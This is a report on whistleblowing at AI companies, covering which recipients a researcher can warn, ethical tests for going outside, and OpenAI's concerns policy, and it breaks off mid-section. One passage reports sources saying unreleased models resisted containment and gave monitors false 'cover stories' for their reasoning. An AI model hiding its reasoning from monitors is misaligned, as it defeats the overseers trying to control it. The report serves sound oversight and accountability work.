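# Internal escalation, regulators, legislatures or the press: where AI researchers can take risk warnings

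## What an AI risk warning is and who can receive it

An AI risk warning is a statement by someone who works on artificial intelligence (AI) that a system, a practice or the direction of the field may cause serious harm. It may or may not reveal confidential facts. Researchers have given such warnings in messages to a manager, in testimony to legislators and in resignation letters that millions of people read. Much of the debate about these warnings is over who should receive them.

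Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks her colleagues are testing a new model carelessly. For example, they planned six weeks of tests to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, then cut them to one week to meet a launch date. She could raise this inside the company or with an independent safety organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models and investigates incidents. She could report it to a regulator or to a government safety institute such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests and studies advanced AI. She could also tell legislators, or tell the public on social media or through a journalist.

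Her employer is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, in which they state which severe risks they will test for and what safeguards they will have in place before they train or release a model that poses those risks.

### The recipients, and the names for telling them

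In this report, whistleblowing means that a current or former member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to act on it. It has narrower names depending on who receives the disclosure.

| Recipient | Name for telling it | What it can do with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company: managers, a safety committee, the board | Internal escalation | Change the tests; delay or cancel the release |
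| An independent safety organisation | No settled name; "consultation" is close | Judge the evidence and advise, without power to compel |
| A regulator or government safety institute | External reporting | A regulator can investigate and penalise within its legal powers; an institute can test models and advise the government |
| A legislature | External reporting | Hold hearings, demand documents, pass laws |
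| The public, directly or through the press | Public disclosure | Put pressure on all the others |

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser division with three levels, which are the employer, a governmental body and the public, where "public" means anyone outside the company and the relevant parts of government. This puts a confidential talk with one METR analyst in the same category as a post to the whole internet. The post can do more damage if the researcher turns out to be wrong, which is a good reason to keep the two apart. There is also a case for separating legislators from regulators, because a legislature can write new rules while a regulator applies existing ones. PEER's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* (2021), a guide written mainly for US federal employees, makes this separation by listing Congress alongside law enforcement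 and "other official channels".

Scholars disagree about whether internal escalation counts as whistleblowing. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, a teaching text on engineering ethics, restricts the word to someone who passes information to a party, inside or outside the organization, whom "he or she is not authorized to contact". By that definition, a researcher who tells her own manager would be doing her job, and would become a whistleblower only if she went over the manager's head. A paper on the Australian debate, also titled *Whistleblowing*, counts internal reports as whistleblowing because the vast majority of whistleblowers at first expected the internal report to put things right.

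The wider view fits work at AI companies better, because safety researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) routinely report dangers there. Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that an employer can use that routine to argue that such people were "merely doing their job" and so have no claim to legal protection as whistleblowers. The narrower view would exclude some of the people most likely to find a problem.

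People usually take a warning to more than one recipient. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of these people made their first report outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report outside it. Lists of famous cases over-represent warnings that became public, so these percentages for external reporting are probably too high for whistleblowers in general, but Beri and Baker note that earlier research without that bias found the same shift towards external reporting.

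### Three kinds of concern

The researcher with the shortened tests could be worried about any of three things, and the right recipient may depend on which.

If the company's published framework promises six weeks of biological testing, her concern is a **breach**, meaning that the company has broken a law or one of its own published safety rules. Anyone who receives the warning can compare the promise with the test schedule. Breaking a law and breaking a company promise have different consequences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, observes that a company could release a model without following its own safety protocol and violate no existing law, though some jurisdictions have since legislated on this. But her task is much the same either way, because there is a written standard and a record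 of what people did.

Now suppose the framework includes a promise of testing but doesn't specify how long, and no law does either. Her warning is then about a **specific danger** that breaks no rule. She can still say which model, which test and what might go wrong, but whoever hears her needs expertise to judge whether one week is enough. Thirteen current and former AI company employees complained of this situation in the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", writing that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI in February 2026 is a public example of a warning that did not need to allege anything illegal. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes her objection to the plan to put advertising inside ChatGPT. She argued that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and their relationships,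 and that a business that used those disclosures to sell advertising would have reason to influence people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect.

Or perhaps she thinks six weeks would have been no better than one, because companies are on course to build systems that no test will make safe. That is a **general forecast** that the technology may end in catastrophe. In the same week as Hitzig's essay, Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter in which he told readers, "The world is in peril." In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, left with a series of posts about "superhuman systems that can hack anything". Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety* reported that the posts had more than 100 million views.

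Real warnings mix these categories. Sharma also hinted that Anthropic found it hard to let its values govern its decisions, and Coxon accused two named companies of putting the race ahead of safety. Some warnings fit none of them well. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 over what he saw as a careless culture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as wanting to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws", and adds that Robinson's worries are fairly mundane, with human extinction low among them. It is hard for an official to act on a complaint about culture until someone ties it to particular tests or launches, which makes it a warning about a breach or a specific danger.

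### How far the idea of whistleblowing stretches

Classic whistleblowing fits a breach almost perfectly. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes the business ethicist John Boatright's definition, in which a member or former member of an organisation voluntarily releases "non-public information" about conduct that is illegal, immoral or significantly against the public interest, and does so as a moral protest and outside the normal channels. The same work divides the act into elements that include a target (those responsible), a subject (what they did) and information (generally a document that is evidence of it). In a breach, the researcher can identify every element. The target is whoever cut the tests, the subject is the cut, and the information is the test schedule before and after.

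A specific danger fits less neatly. It involves non-public information, but the misconduct is disputable, since a manager may sincerely believe that one week was enough. Boatright's phrase about the public interest probably covers it.

A forecast doesn't accuse anyone of a past act, and it may not reveal a secret either. Coxon's prediction of superhuman systems revealed none, because outside academics and the heads of the companies had been saying similar things for years.

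A warning about future harm can still count as whistleblowing. The Australian paper's definition expressly includes "anticipated wrongdoing", and an engineer who reports that a bridge will fail next winter is surely a whistleblower. But the definition also requires that the wrongdoing be within the organisation's ability to control. The engineer's employer can close the bridge, whereas a single AI company that stopped work would leave its competitors running. Mint reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI firms to coordinate any slowdown, which suggests that he does not think one firm can manage it. Each company does control its own share of the risk, so a forecaster can still reasonably address an employer, but the warning then becomes more an argument about policy than a disclosure.

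Tools made for whistleblowers therefore suit forecasts badly, though none of this makes forecasts less likely to be true or less important. The philosopher Richard De George's tests for going outside an organisation require that the organisation threatens serious harm, and a duty to speak also requires documented evidence of that harm. Legal protections mostly cover reports of a violation or a definite danger. But a forecast also needs less justification, because someone who publishes one betrays no confidence and, if wrong, has not ruined a particular colleague's reputation.

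### Why it takes an insider

Warnings from inside AI companies matter because the companies hold the evidence. They run most of the tests, on models that nobody else has, and they choose what to publish. Bommasani and colleagues report that most of what outsiders know about developers' practices is what the developers chose to release. They cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. The average score was 47% for disclosure about risks, 31% for disclosure about measures to reduce them, and 15% for disclosure about effects after release. Those scores are two years old, and the gap between what insiders and outsiders know now has another cause, because companies keep models that differ from the ones they sell.

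*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models were hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or produced a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and readers cannot check what they saw, but the companies' replies did not dispute the general picture. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff at both companies were also debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only in-house. If that happens, outside researchers will no longer be able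 to find problems by using those models, and will depend even more on what the companies or their employees tell them.

Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud in other industries, against 16.5% for internal audits. They take the figures from Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which argues that whistleblowing works particularly well where companies largely regulate themselves. The figures are a rough guide at best to what insiders might contribute in AI, because they cover only fraud that somebody eventually found, and fraud is easier to recognise than a badly designed safety test.

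At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample worked for the organisation they reported, partly because people usually use the word "whistleblower" to mean an insider. The two definite exceptions could work from outside because the evidence was available there. Harry Markopolos used the performance figures of Bernard Madoff's fund to work out that its claimed returns could not be real, and Erin Brockovich helped to build a case about polluted groundwater that had reached people's wells. A dangerous capability found in an internal test leaves no such evidence outside the organisation until someone uses it or the model acts on it.

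Government has difficulty learning what AI companies know, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to the speed of progress, the opacity of the models even to experts, a shortage of technical staff in US agencies and distrust between Washington and Silicon Valley. Knowledge is also uneven within companies. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior managers may know things that their board does not, with potentially serious results. Sometimes only a few people on one team know about a risk, so a researcher who escalates it internally may be telling the directors about it for the first time.

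Insiders have the greatest advantage when warning of a breach or a specific danger, because the deciding facts are recorded in a schedule or a test log. Their advantage is smaller for a forecast, but someone who has worked with next year's model has still seen evidence that a professor has not. Insiders can still disagree about what to conclude. Mills's sources had direct knowledge of the internal debates, yet some believed that researchers could solve the control problem, while others believed that companies should stop training new models entirely.

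## Ethical tests for taking a warning outside the company

Philosophers tend to think that taking a warning outside an organisation needs a justification, even when the danger is real. In *Corporate whistleblowing*, Novakovic (2023) identifies two wrongs that a whistleblower may commit. She breaks a promise of confidentiality, which researchers at AI companies have usually made, and she is disloyal to colleagues, some of whom may lose their jobs. Good reasons can outweigh both wrongs, but they may leave what Novakovic calls "moral residue", such as a duty to apologise or make amends. One reason to speak out is the duty not to harm the public, which the researcher might breach by staying silent.

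### De George's five conditions

Richard De George's conditions are the usual starting point for deciding when the duty to the public wins. He wrote them for engineers and other employees of large corporations who worry about the safety of a product. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, gives the original wording, which comes in two stages. It is permissible for an employee to go public if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
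2. she has told her superiors about her concern; and
3. having got nowhere with her immediate superiors, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

It is obligatory if two more things are true:

4. she has documents that would persuade a reasonable and impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

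The harm has to be serious because publicity itself damages the company and employees who had no part in the decision. The superior comes next because he can often fix the fault fastest and may not know about it. The board comes after him because the obstacle may be one stubborn manager, in which case the company as a whole has not yet refused to act.

The two conditions for a duty depend on what the whistleblower stands to lose. *The ethics of whistleblowing* (Bellaby, 2017) quotes the principle behind them. De George thought it plausible that people must prevent harm to others when this requires little sacrifice, and must prevent great harm to a great many people "even at considerable expense to ourselves". Going public usually requires a significant sacrifice. If the researcher has no documents, her company can deny everything, and she may lose her job without making anyone safer. She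 may also lose it without making anyone safer if her documents are perfect but nobody who reads them could stop the launch. A duty to make a large sacrifice is only plausible where the sacrifice is likely to achieve something.

It seems odd that De George's conditions apparently let an employee accuse her company in public with nothing in writing, so long as the harm would be serious and she has already been to the board. Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* is stricter about evidence, since it rules out disclosing any information without adequate evidence. That seems the better rule for an accusation against identifiable people.

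Later versions of the list relax other conditions. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a lesson for engineering students, doesn't require the employee to exhaust every internal procedure if the danger to others or to herself makes that unreasonable. She needs only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost. The lesson also covers harm from a "product or policy". That change is important for AI companies because a model used only in-house is not a product in the ordinary sense, though it may be just as dangerous.

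Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, objects that De George's line between permission and duty ignores the employee. He cites a 1999 study by Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, in which about two thirds of whistleblowers lost their jobs or had to retire, and 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety. He compares whistleblowing to selling one's house and car and sending the money to starving people in Africa, which he says would save more lives than any whistleblower has, but which almost nobody does. He argues that people who will not make that sacrifice should not say others are obliged to make a similar one. He adds that calling whistleblowing a duty is inconsistent with calling whistleblowers heroes, since a hero does more than duty demands.

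Bouville is right that the original conditions leave out what the employee could suffer for speaking out, but this is easy to add. In Bellaby's version, an employee has a right to speak out, but not a duty, when the backlash would be severe and her responsibility is small. If the harm she would be warning about is extreme, she has a duty unless speaking out would bring something like a real threat to her life. Rank also matters, because a senior person can see more of the organisation and has more power to change it. So a head of safety might have a duty to speak out about shortened safety tests when a new recruit would only have a right to.

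### Complicity, and what it means for people who build the system

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis (1996), a philosopher of professional ethics, argues that De George's approach, which he calls the standard theory, conflicts with what we know about actual whistleblowers in three ways. The theory starts from a duty to prevent harm when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice, yet whistleblowers suffer heavily for speaking out. Many of them reveal wrongdoing that threatens no further injury. And they often fail to prevent whatever harm there was.

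His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and later testified to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. The testimony came too late to save the seven astronauts, but it could help prevent a false account of why they died. It is hard to call a false account a harm of the kind De George had in mind. It is much easier to call it a wrong, and Boisjoly would have shared in that wrong if he had kept quiet.

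Davis proposes that the duty to speak comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. On this theory, a person who belongs to an organisation voluntarily must reveal what she has learned through her work if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. She doesn't need to expect that speaking will prevent harm, because the point is to stop taking part in the wrongdoing.

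A. David Kline defends the older view in *On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006), arguing that the supposed paradoxes come from misunderstanding the standard theory or misreading the famous cases, including Challenger. Governments encourage and protect whistleblowers even though a disclosure can damage a company's reputation, put its employees out of work and lose its shareholders money. Kline's main objection is that this policy makes sense if disclosures prevent harm to the public, but is much harder to explain if their purpose is to keep an employee from being complicit in wrongdoing. It is not obvious why everyone else should bear those losses for the employee's sake.

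I think the objection refutes complicity as a complete theory of whistleblowing, but it is much weaker against complicity as an account of one person's duty.

 Society may protect whistleblowers because of what their disclosures prevent, while an individual whistleblower speaks because she cannot go on contributing to a wrong.

Under Davis's theory, AI safety researchers cannot assume that their job title keeps them out of the wrong. Suppose that three employees know that their company cut its biological tests from six weeks to one. One trained the model, another ran the tests, and the third works on billing software and heard about the cut over lunch. If all three hold the same documents, De George's conditions apply to them equally, but Davis's theory places the duty only on the first two. The tester's job is to make the model safer, but if the company cites her week of tests as evidence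 that the model is safe, her work helps make a careless launch look careful.

Complicity also comes in degrees. Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, argues that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to counteract an unjust practice, and that their responsibility differs accordingly. An engineer who wrote a small part of the training code would then bear less responsibility than the executive who approved the launch. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* extends complicity to people whose only contribution is their silence. Its example is someone who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing his students and fails to report it. If that argument is right, the billing engineer could also be complicit by staying silent.

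Resigning may not settle the matter, because the company may keep using a training method the researcher invented for years after she leaves, so her past work goes on contributing. One could also object that the theory sometimes excuses people too easily. Someone who moved to a harmless project before contributing anything to a dangerous launch would be blameless under the theory, though the launch would still go ahead. In that case, De George's question of whether she could prevent the harm seems more important.

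### Why try internal channels first, and when not to

The last-resort condition, which requires trying internal channels before going outside, matters most in practice because it determines the order in which people hear a warning. One argument for it is that employees owe their companies loyalty, but not everyone accepts this. According to CIO Wiki, the business ethicist Ronald Duska sees employment as an exchange of labour for money, which is not enough to create a duty of loyalty.

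A better argument is that the researcher may be wrong. Kumar and Santoro discuss a version of it from the political theorist Rahul Sagar. He argues that someone who leaks state secrets never knows all the constraints that the decision-makers faced, or all the consequences of publication, and so should respect the government's decision to keep the secret. Kumar and Santoro reply that every choice under uncertainty has this problem, and that Sagar's standard would forbid almost any disclosure. They are right, but Sagar's point is still a good reason to ask before accusing. Perhaps an outside laboratory ran the other five weeks of biological tests. The researcher could learn this from her manager in an afternoon. If she went to a newspaper first, she might learn it only after the paper had reported that her colleagues were reckless.

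Internal reports also do less collateral harm. Bellaby writes about intelligence agencies, where the people who hear an internal report already have security clearance and can discuss the details freely. Each additional person who learns a secret makes a further leak more likely, through incompetence, bribery or blackmail. AI companies hold some such secrets, such as a model's detailed answers to questions about making pathogens.

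All three arguments assume that somebody inside will listen. Kumar and Santoro allow disclosure when internal procedures do not exist, are too limited, or get in the way of a remedy. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, requires people who leak state secrets to try lawful means first "unless they would be useless". Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, met this requirement. He filed two official protests about the Tuskegee experiment, in which the service left Black men with syphilis untreated, before he gave the story to the *Washington Star*.

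Delmas also describes four whistleblowers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, who used only internal and lawful means. The FBI harassed them, and the Department of Justice prosecuted one, Thomas Drake. This happened before Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about the agency's mass surveillance in 2013. An employee who has watched colleagues suffer for using the official channel has evidence that using it does more harm than good, and she does not need to try it herself first.

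Another exception to reporting internally first applies when superiors are part of the wrongdoing. Bellaby doubts that internal reports will achieve much when the wrongdoing is a long-standing policy or an order from management, or when secrecy has changed how people inside see their own behaviour. But almost every serious complaint concerns something management chose, so if management's involvement were enough, almost nobody with a serious complaint would have to report internally. It would be more reasonable to require some sign that the people at the top already know the facts and are hiding them, or that they have punished others for raising them.

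An urgent threat can justify going outside the company before trying every alternative. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits*, a textbook chapter on professional ethics, lets professionals break a confidence when a threat is major, credible, clear, and so close that there is little or no time to look for another solution. European Union law makes a similar exception for whistleblowers who go public. Trying the alternatives first can take years. Novakovic recounts that Jeff Morris spent five years trying to make the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the financial regulator deal with planners who gave customers harmful advice, and went to the media only in 2013. A researcher whose company launches its model next week may have time for only one message to her manager and one to the board.

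Some philosophers reject the idea that whistleblowing is a last resort. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) divides the field into two kinds of view. "Extrema Ratio" views, named from the Latin for last resort, treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of individual conscience. "Deontic" views treat it as a duty, part of the ordinary practice by which members of an organisation answer to one another and correct the organisation's mistakes.

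*Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2018) argues that individual dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty, and that the duty belongs instead to the organisation's practices of public accountability. In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (Bocchiola and Ceva, 2021), they defend a "normalized resort" to whistleblowing as part of the ethics of holding an office. De George bases the duty to speak on the power to prevent harm, Davis on a share in the wrong, and Ceva and Bocchiola on the whistleblower's role.

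If reporting is part of the job, there is no reason to delay it until everything else has failed. Santoro, replying to a related account by Ceva and Ferretti, insists that disclosure should remain a last resort. Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, objects on more practical grounds that the organisational view relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well, so it offers little help inside an intelligence agency, where secrecy is normal and wrongdoing may be systematic.

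Both sides have a point, and they are partly discussing different stages of raising a warning. A researcher who reports shortened tests to a working safety committee at an AI company is doing her job, and it would be strange to ask her to justify the report as an act of conscience. Once the committee ignores her, the organisational view offers much less guidance, and she again faces De George's question of whether to go outside the company.

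### What to disclose, to whom and when

Even when a researcher is justified in going outside the company, proportionality requires that the disclosure reveal no more, and to no more people, than the danger calls for. Bellaby weighs the damage that disclosure would do, plus any benefits of keeping the secret, against the damage that the hidden activity does, plus any benefits of revealing it. He deliberately weights this comparison towards disclosure. Even side effects can count in favour of disclosure, while benefits count in favour of secrecy only if they serve the purpose of intelligence work, which is to protect people. An AI company could fairly object to this, because its commercial secrets and its employees' jobs surely count for something even though they do not protect the public.

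Choosing what to disclose is often easier than it looks. To show that the company cut its tests, the researcher needs to release only the two schedules, not the test questions or the model's answers, which might help someone make a weapon. Bellaby asks whistleblowers and journalists to sanitise what they release in this way, and one of Delmas's conditions for leaking state secrets is that the leaker takes serious precautions against harm. It is hard to take such care with a large leak. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, leaked more than 750,000 classified documents to WikiLeaks, far more than one person could have checked line by line.

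She can also cut too much from a warning. Kumar and Santoro require a disclosure to be as informative as possible for its audience, and a warning with all the evidence removed is just an assertion. What she should say therefore depends on whom she tells. A regulator with secure facilities could read the model's answers in full, and might need to. A newspaper could not safely print them, and most of its readers would learn nothing useful from the technical details.

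De George's conditions are less helpful for choosing a recipient, because they concern "going public" and do not distinguish a confidential report to an official from a front-page story. Bellaby says the audience must match the situation. He does not require a fixed sequence from management to full publicity, but he forbids going straight to wide disclosure merely because it is easy or quick. He also gives three reasons why the public can be a proper audience for intelligence secrets: the agencies act to protect the public, people have a right to know about harm they are suffering, and together they have the power to force a change. The last two also apply to AI, but the first applies less well because a private company does not ordinarily act on the public's behalf.

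Delmas's conditions for leaking state secrets also bear on this choice. She thinks such leaks need special justification in a democracy because the leaker defies democratically made law. A company's confidentiality agreement lacks democratic authority, so her test is stricter than necessary for ordinary business information. It seems about right for the few things an AI company knows that would be as dangerous in the wrong hands as a state secret. She is more permissive about subject matter, which can include programmes and policies that the public ought to know about and debate, as well as serious wrongdoing. An AI company's plan to keep its most powerful models for its own use might qualify, even if nobody did anything wrong in making the plan.

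Waiting for stronger evidence can make a researcher's warning less useful. A week before the launch, she may have only the schedule and her own concern to go on, but the company can still run the tests. If she waits until a month after the launch, she may have proof that the model is dangerous, but some users will already have had access to it. It makes sense to work out the latest date at which an outside recipient could still act on the warning, and to give the company as much of the time before then as possible.

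When the calculation has no clear result, Bellaby advises choosing the disclosure least likely to do harm. Another reason to follow this advice is that a person who has told a regulator can still go to the press later, but cannot take back a disclosure to the press.

### When the harm is a disputed forecast

These tests work best for a danger that someone can document. A forecast that AI may end in catastrophe is hard to judge by nearly all of them, beginning with the requirement of serious harm. De George writes of harm that a product "will" do, which assumes that its likelihood is already settled. If likelihood doesn't matter, any imagined disaster, including human extinction, meets the requirement. If the researcher multiplies the size of the harm by its probability, a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any disclosure, even if it is very unlikely to happen.

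Minnesota State's requirement that a threat be major, clear and credible would prevent this, but it would also exclude many sincere and careful forecasts. The chapter's account of the Tarasoff case shows how hard it is to base duties on predictions. In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was stalking Tatiana Tarasoff, and threatened to kill her. The psychologist told the police, who questioned the man and let him go, and he later murdered her. A California court ruled in 1974 that therapists must warn an identifiable victim. Mental health professionals objected that they can seldom predict accurately what their clients will do, and in 1976 the court replaced the duty to warn with a vaguer duty to protect the public. The case involved a named victim and an explicit threat, which forecasts about AI generally lack.

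A different problem with internal reporting is telling when it has failed. It has clearly failed if a manager hides a breach. But a manager might instead listen to a researcher's forecast and explain why he thinks catastrophe is much less likely than she does. The channel has then worked, even though she still believes he is wrong. Counting disagreement as failure would let her go outside the company after one meeting, while never counting it would bar her from warning outsiders even if she were right about a catastrophic danger.

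The researcher can resolve this by separating her forecast from any secrets that support it. The forecast alone reveals nothing confidential, so she can make it public immediately, and other experts can correct its mistakes at least as well as a manager could. The last-resort condition should still apply to the confidential test result she would like to attach as evidence.

De George would probably say she has no *duty* to publish her forecast. Reasonable people who have seen the same internal evidence disagree about what it implies, so she is unlikely to convince an impartial observer. Her disclosure alone is also unlikely to prevent a catastrophe that several competing companies could cause.

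Davis's theory gives a less comfortable answer, because the duty applies only if the researcher's belief is true. Her work may be contributing to an enormous wrong if she is right and to none if she is mistaken, and she may not know whether she has the duty until it is too late to matter. She could instead say that the wrong is exposing people to a serious risk without their agreement, whether or not the disaster happens. She would then not have to wait for the outcome, though she and her manager would still disagree about whether the risk is serious.

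How others judge a researcher who takes a warning outside the company will depend partly on luck. Bouville compares the engineer behind the Quebec Bridge with Christopher Columbus. The bridge collapsed in 1907 because its design went beyond what anyone had shown to work, while Columbus took a far wilder risk and became famous for it. Success may even hurt the reputation of someone who warns of disaster, because a warning that persuades companies to change course can look afterwards like a false alarm.

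Kumar and Santoro suggest that a disclosure has some initial justification if the whistleblower expects it to harm her more than it benefits her. This test doesn't depend on the outcome, so an audience that cannot check a forecast can still ask what the forecaster gave up to make it. That sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people are often wrong. Bouville would add that motives are irrelevant, since someone who saves a life out of greed has still saved it.

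Timing is probably the hardest part. A researcher warning about shortened tests knows from the launch date how long she can wait. A forecast has no such deadline, and if she waits until every reasonable observer agrees with her, they may agree only once the event has happened. So she has good reason to speak while the evidence is still weak, provided that she says how weak it is, gives a probability if she has one, and explains what would change her mind.

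## The case for warning the company first

Most people who find something wrong at work first tell someone at work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for tips about financial misconduct, reported in 2021 that three quarters of the people it rewarded had first raised the matter inside their organisation. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, predicts that the share will be at least as high in AI. Loyalty and habit explain some of this, but a researcher who feels no loyalty to her employer would still have good reasons to warn the company first.

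One reason to warn the company first is that it can check a researcher's claim faster than anyone else. Suppose she reports that one week of biological testing was too short. Her colleagues have the model and the test logs, can talk to the people who ran the tests, and might be able to start the missing tests that night. An outsider would have to ask for access and then learn how the tests work. OpenAI argues similarly in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which recommends raising most safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions because resolving them can be "a high context endeavor". The company's advantage matters most for a specific danger, which takes expertise to judge, and less for a breach.

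The company can also act on the answer at once, because the executive who set the launch date can postpone it the same afternoon without holding a hearing or proving that anyone broke a law. Executives have selfish reasons to listen, too. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* notes that Alphabet's shares fell 9%, a loss of $100 billion in market value, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The incentive is weaker when delay costs the company money and the harm would fall on other people.

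An internal report also keeps dangerous information among people who already have it, as Bellaby argued of intelligence agencies, and protects commercial secrets. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes "raising concerns" from revealing trade secrets, and forbids the latter except where the law protects the disclosure. Companies have sometimes taken the argument about trade secrets too far. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the grounds that these could expose trade secrets. Still, a company that worries about leaks should want its internal channels to work. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who worked on the Snowden documents, describes sources who had usually raised a concern informally more than once and then tried an official channel before calling a reporter.

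Finally, researchers need to be able to argue openly with one another. On a good safety team, someone will write in a shared document that a new safeguard looks useless, and someone else will reply with a test that might prove it. If they expected to read the exchange in a newspaper, they would write less and their managers would let fewer people see the results, which would make the next danger harder to find. *Call on AI Companies*, a post announcing an AIWI campaign, observes that research and engineering rely on discussion, so people normally escalate concerns internally, especially concerns that are less clear-cut than fraud or bribery.

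Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal reports do good. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This is only a correlation, and firms that encourage reports may be better run in other ways. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of a danger that no law covers yet.

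The main argument against telling the company first is that it exposes the researcher to retaliation. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented involve people who first reported internally. The three-quarters figure covers a different group, people who won rewards, so the two cannot be compared directly. If they could, they would imply that internal reporting multiplies the odds of retaliation by about six. Some of the difference is surely real, because an employer cannot easily punish someone it does not know about.

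AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. It also quotes the National Whistleblower Center, whose general advice is to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest. That advice draws heavily on securities cases, where the people who receive a report may be the ones who committed the fraud. It applies well to a researcher who thinks her managers are hiding a breach, but it seems excessive for one who wants to ask why the tests are so short.

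The channel a researcher chooses affects how much protection she gets and whether her warning reaches anyone who can use it. She needs to know whether she can reach each channel directly, whether it is independent of management, and whether it can stop anything.

### OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI replaced a three-page policy from 2024 with a 13-page one that covers employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can take concerns to a manager, the Compliance team, or the Integrity Line, Compliance's reporting service, which lets people stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions.

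OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies the report. An allegation of misconduct, which includes an intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies, leads to something like an ordinary workplace investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. OpenAI updates the person who made the report within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. In retaliation cases and some others, it may also check on them 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

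OpenAI handles an "AI Safety Concern" differently, defining it as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The Compliance team consults specialists and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are and stop there, or it may take the matter to senior leadership or one of the safety committees. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

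The researcher with the shortened tests might be able to use either route. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published safety framework, as an example of a safety concern. If she has reason to think that somebody deliberately broke the framework, it would make sense to report misconduct, because she would get an investigator and a timetable. If she only thinks that one week is too short, the safety review will mostly establish whether the right people knew. That is useful if nobody told the directors about the cut, but an executive who knew everything and chose to take the risk could easily pass the review.

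Two bodies above the Compliance team deal with launches. In the Safety Advisory Group, staff from across the company assess a model's risks and the measures against them. The group makes recommendations to leadership, as OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) explains, so it cannot stop a launch that leadership wants. OpenAI says the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee is also responsible for approving the company's framework for launches.

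In September 2024, the committee's members all came from outside the company's management. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Only Kolter was an AI researcher, so the committee would probably depend on OpenAI's staff to explain a technical warning.

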